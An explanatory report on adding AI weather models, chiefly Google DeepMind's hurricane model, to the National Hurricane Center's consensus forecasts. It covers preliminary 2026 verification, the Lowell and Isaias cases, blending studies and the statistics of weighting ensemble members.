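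NHC has not published a measurement of GDMI's effect on either kind of consensus. Comparing TVCN's errors in 2025 and 2026 would not isolate that effect, because NHC also changed other members. The share of TVCN's Atlantic members that depend on the GFS fell from six of nine to three of six, which alone could have improved TVCN in 2026. To measure GDMI's contribution, NHC would need to recalculate the 2026 consensus without GDMI for the same cases, as HCCA's developers did with earlier inputs.

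### Preliminary results for 2026

All scores for 2026 are preliminary because NHC issues its verification report only after completing the season's best tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) presents figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who wrote several of its verification reports. The figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. GDMI had the smallest track errors of all publicly available guidance, and its five-day error was up to 30 percent smaller than the official forecast's.

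HCCA was the best guidance for intensity, while GDMI roughly matched the official forecast. If GDMI had already joined HCCA by then, it may have contributed to HCCA's success, but the published scores can't show whether it did. The sample is probably mostly Pacific storms, because the Atlantic had no hurricane until October.

GDMI was less steady than the official forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September. GDMI had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts moved back and forth before settling on a more easterly path. Franklin thought NHC's forecasts converged on the right track faster, with more consistent timing. Averaging several models would probably have damped some of these swings.

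Hurricane Isaias, in October, was a harder test for a consensus because the models split into two groups, with the physics-based models taking the storm farther west and the AI models farther east. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued on 8 October, relied more on GDMI and HCCA, which it called "our best performing track guidance this year". Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, the next evening as a Category 2 hurricane. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models had first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model had favoured the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

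In such a split, an equal-weight average stays close to the larger group. If TVCN's five physics-based members all put landfall 120 miles west of GDMI's position, the average of all six is 100 miles west of it. A method that gives outliers less weight would move the forecast even farther from GDMI. Only a record of past accuracy can justify giving the lone member more weight.

EconoTimes reported that on 7 October the HCCA and GDMI tracks were both east of the official forecast. HCCA's track would be easy to explain if HCCA already included GDMI, but the track doesn't prove that it did, because HCCA can produce a forecast outside the range of its inputs. If HCCA did include GDMI, their agreement was weaker evidence for an eastern track than it appeared.

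*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary comparison of ensembles by the company HurriLab. HurriLab's score combines track error with how closely an ensemble's members agree. Google DeepMind's ensembles did best, followed by the AI ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service, then those centres' physics-based ensembles. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it at least 24 hours too late. The comparison covers one storm and does not include TVCN or HCCA. NHC's director told NPR that the official intensity forecast had done better than Google DeepMind's model.

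### Weak intensity forecasts from other AI models

Other AI models have been much better at forecasting tracks than intensity. ECMWF's AI model forecast tracks about as well as GDMI in 2025, but Local 10 reports that its intensity forecasts had essentially negative skill, meaning they were worse than a simple climatological baseline. The model greatly underestimated the storms' winds. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single AI forecast, not to the AI ensemble.

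GDMI's training data may explain why it did better. Grid spacing alone doesn't explain the difference, since NHC lists both models at 28 kilometres. GDMI is the only AI model on NHC's list whose training data include the international archive of best tracks, which contains estimates of the storms' actual winds. Reanalyses tend to make intense hurricanes too weak, and a network trained on them alone will reproduce that error.

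A model that is always 30 knots too weak would lower a nine-member average by 3.3 knots, but a weighted consensus could subtract the bias and still use the model's other information. The correction is harder if the error grows with the storm's intensity. If a model forecasts 45 knots for storms that reach 50 and 65 knots for storms that reach 130, a linear correction needs a slope of 4, which also multiplies the model's random errors by 4.

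### Tests of adding AI models

Mark DeMaria and colleagues (2024) made an early assessment of AI models as consensus members in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts from Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction (AIWP) Models*, testing four models on northern-hemisphere storms from 2023. Adding the models to NHC's track consensus reduced its error by up to 11 percent at the longer lead times, but adding them to the intensity consensus made little difference. The AI models' own intensity errors were larger than those of a simple statistical baseline.

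Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, combined ECMWF's AI ensemble with MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's fine-grid physics-based ensemble. They tested the blend on temperature forecasts for 130 British sites from November 2024 to January 2025. At each lead time, they gave the more accurate ensemble a weight of 80 percent and the other 20 percent. MOGREPS-UK was more accurate than the AI ensemble except at day five, but the blend beat both at every lead time from one to five days.

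Sop Nkuiate and colleagues chose which ensemble got the larger weight using scores from the test period itself. This probably inflated the results only slightly, because they made one simple choice per lead time instead of fitting many weights. The blend also had 68 members, compared with 18 for MOGREPS-UK alone, and having more members can by itself improve a probability score. But the blend's average forecast also had a smaller root-mean-square error.

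The benefit of blending depended on how different the ensembles were. MOGREPS-UK improved when blended with either ECMWF's AI ensemble or ECMWF's physics-based one. Blending the two ECMWF ensembles also combined AI with physics, but it worked less well because their errors were more alike. A second AI model could likewise add little to a hurricane consensus if its errors closely follow GDMI's.

Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *TaiJi*, let the weights vary with the weather. They combined three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi) with ECMWF's single physics-based forecast and the mean of its ensemble. For each grid point and lead time, a neural network calculates

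*S* = Σ *wᵢFᵢ* + *d*.

The weights *wᵢ* and the correction *d* depend on the atmosphere's starting state and on the members' forecasts, whereas a superensemble's weights and bias corrections are fixed. The weights *wᵢ* can be negative, and *d* can remove an error that all the members share.

In tests on data from 2020, TaiJi had smaller errors than every member for nearly all variables and lead times up to ten days. Restricting the weights to between 0 and 1 increased the average error of the east-west wind at 850 hectopascals by 5 percent, and removing *d* increased it by 7 percent. Negative weights had often hurt seasonal forecasts, but TaiJi had far more data for learning when to use them. The tests didn't compare TaiJi with a version with fixed weights, so they don't show how much it gained from adapting its weights to the weather.

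For cyclones, Wang and colleagues combined tracks instead of weather maps. A season supplies only a few hundred storm forecasts, so they trained the network on the storms' surroundings at the same time. Compared with an equal-weight average of the five members, the cyclone version had these results in 2020:

| Measure | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Track at 36 h | About 10% |
| Track at 36 h, third of cases with most disagreement | 17% |
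| Track at 48 h | 8.3% |
| Track at 96 h | 6.7% |
| Landfall position at 60–84 h | 13–15% |
| Landfall time at 60–72 h | 20–24% |

Part of this gain came from correcting a shared bias. All five members moved storms too slowly, and at 48 hours their plain average lagged the actual storms by a mean of 42 kilometres. The cyclone version of TaiJi cut this lag to 21 kilometres. If the plain average had a root-mean-square error of 130 kilometres at that lead time, halving the bias alone would reduce the error by about 4 percent, or half of the total improvement. A bias-removed mean might have achieved much of that reduction without a neural network.

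The test also covered only one year and used ERA5, a reanalysis that is not available in time for forecasting. A real-time version would have to use a less complete analysis and, at NHC, older model runs as well.

### When a consensus still beats its best member

By 96 hours, the equal-weight average in the cyclone tests was no better than FuXi, its best member. Whether a consensus beats its best member depends on how much worse the others are and how closely their errors agree. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors of *s*₁ and *s*₂, with *s*₁ the smaller, and a correlation of *r*. Their plain average beats the better one if

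*r* < (3*s*₁² − *s*₂²) / (2*s*₁*s*₂).

The poorer forecast's best weight, as before, is positive only if *r* < *s*₁/*s*₂. Applied to GDMI and HCCA in 2025, again treating average errors as root-mean-square errors, the formulas give these limits:

| 2025 track forecasts | Plain average beats the better forecast if *r* is below | Both best weights are positive if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 h | 0.67 | 0.84 |
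| Atlantic, 72 h | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Atlantic, 120 h | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 h | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 h | 0.38 | 0.72 |

NHC's report doesn't give the correlation between GDMI's and HCCA's errors. If it was 0.5 in both basins, a plain average of the two forecasts at 120 hours would have had an error of about 145 miles in the Atlantic, 11 percent below HCCA's. In the eastern Pacific, the plain average would have had an error of 91 miles, worse than GDMI's 87. The best weights there, 0.8 for GDMI and 0.2 for HCCA, would have reduced the error to 85 miles. The same weights in the Atlantic would have given an error of 157 miles, 12 more than the plain average.
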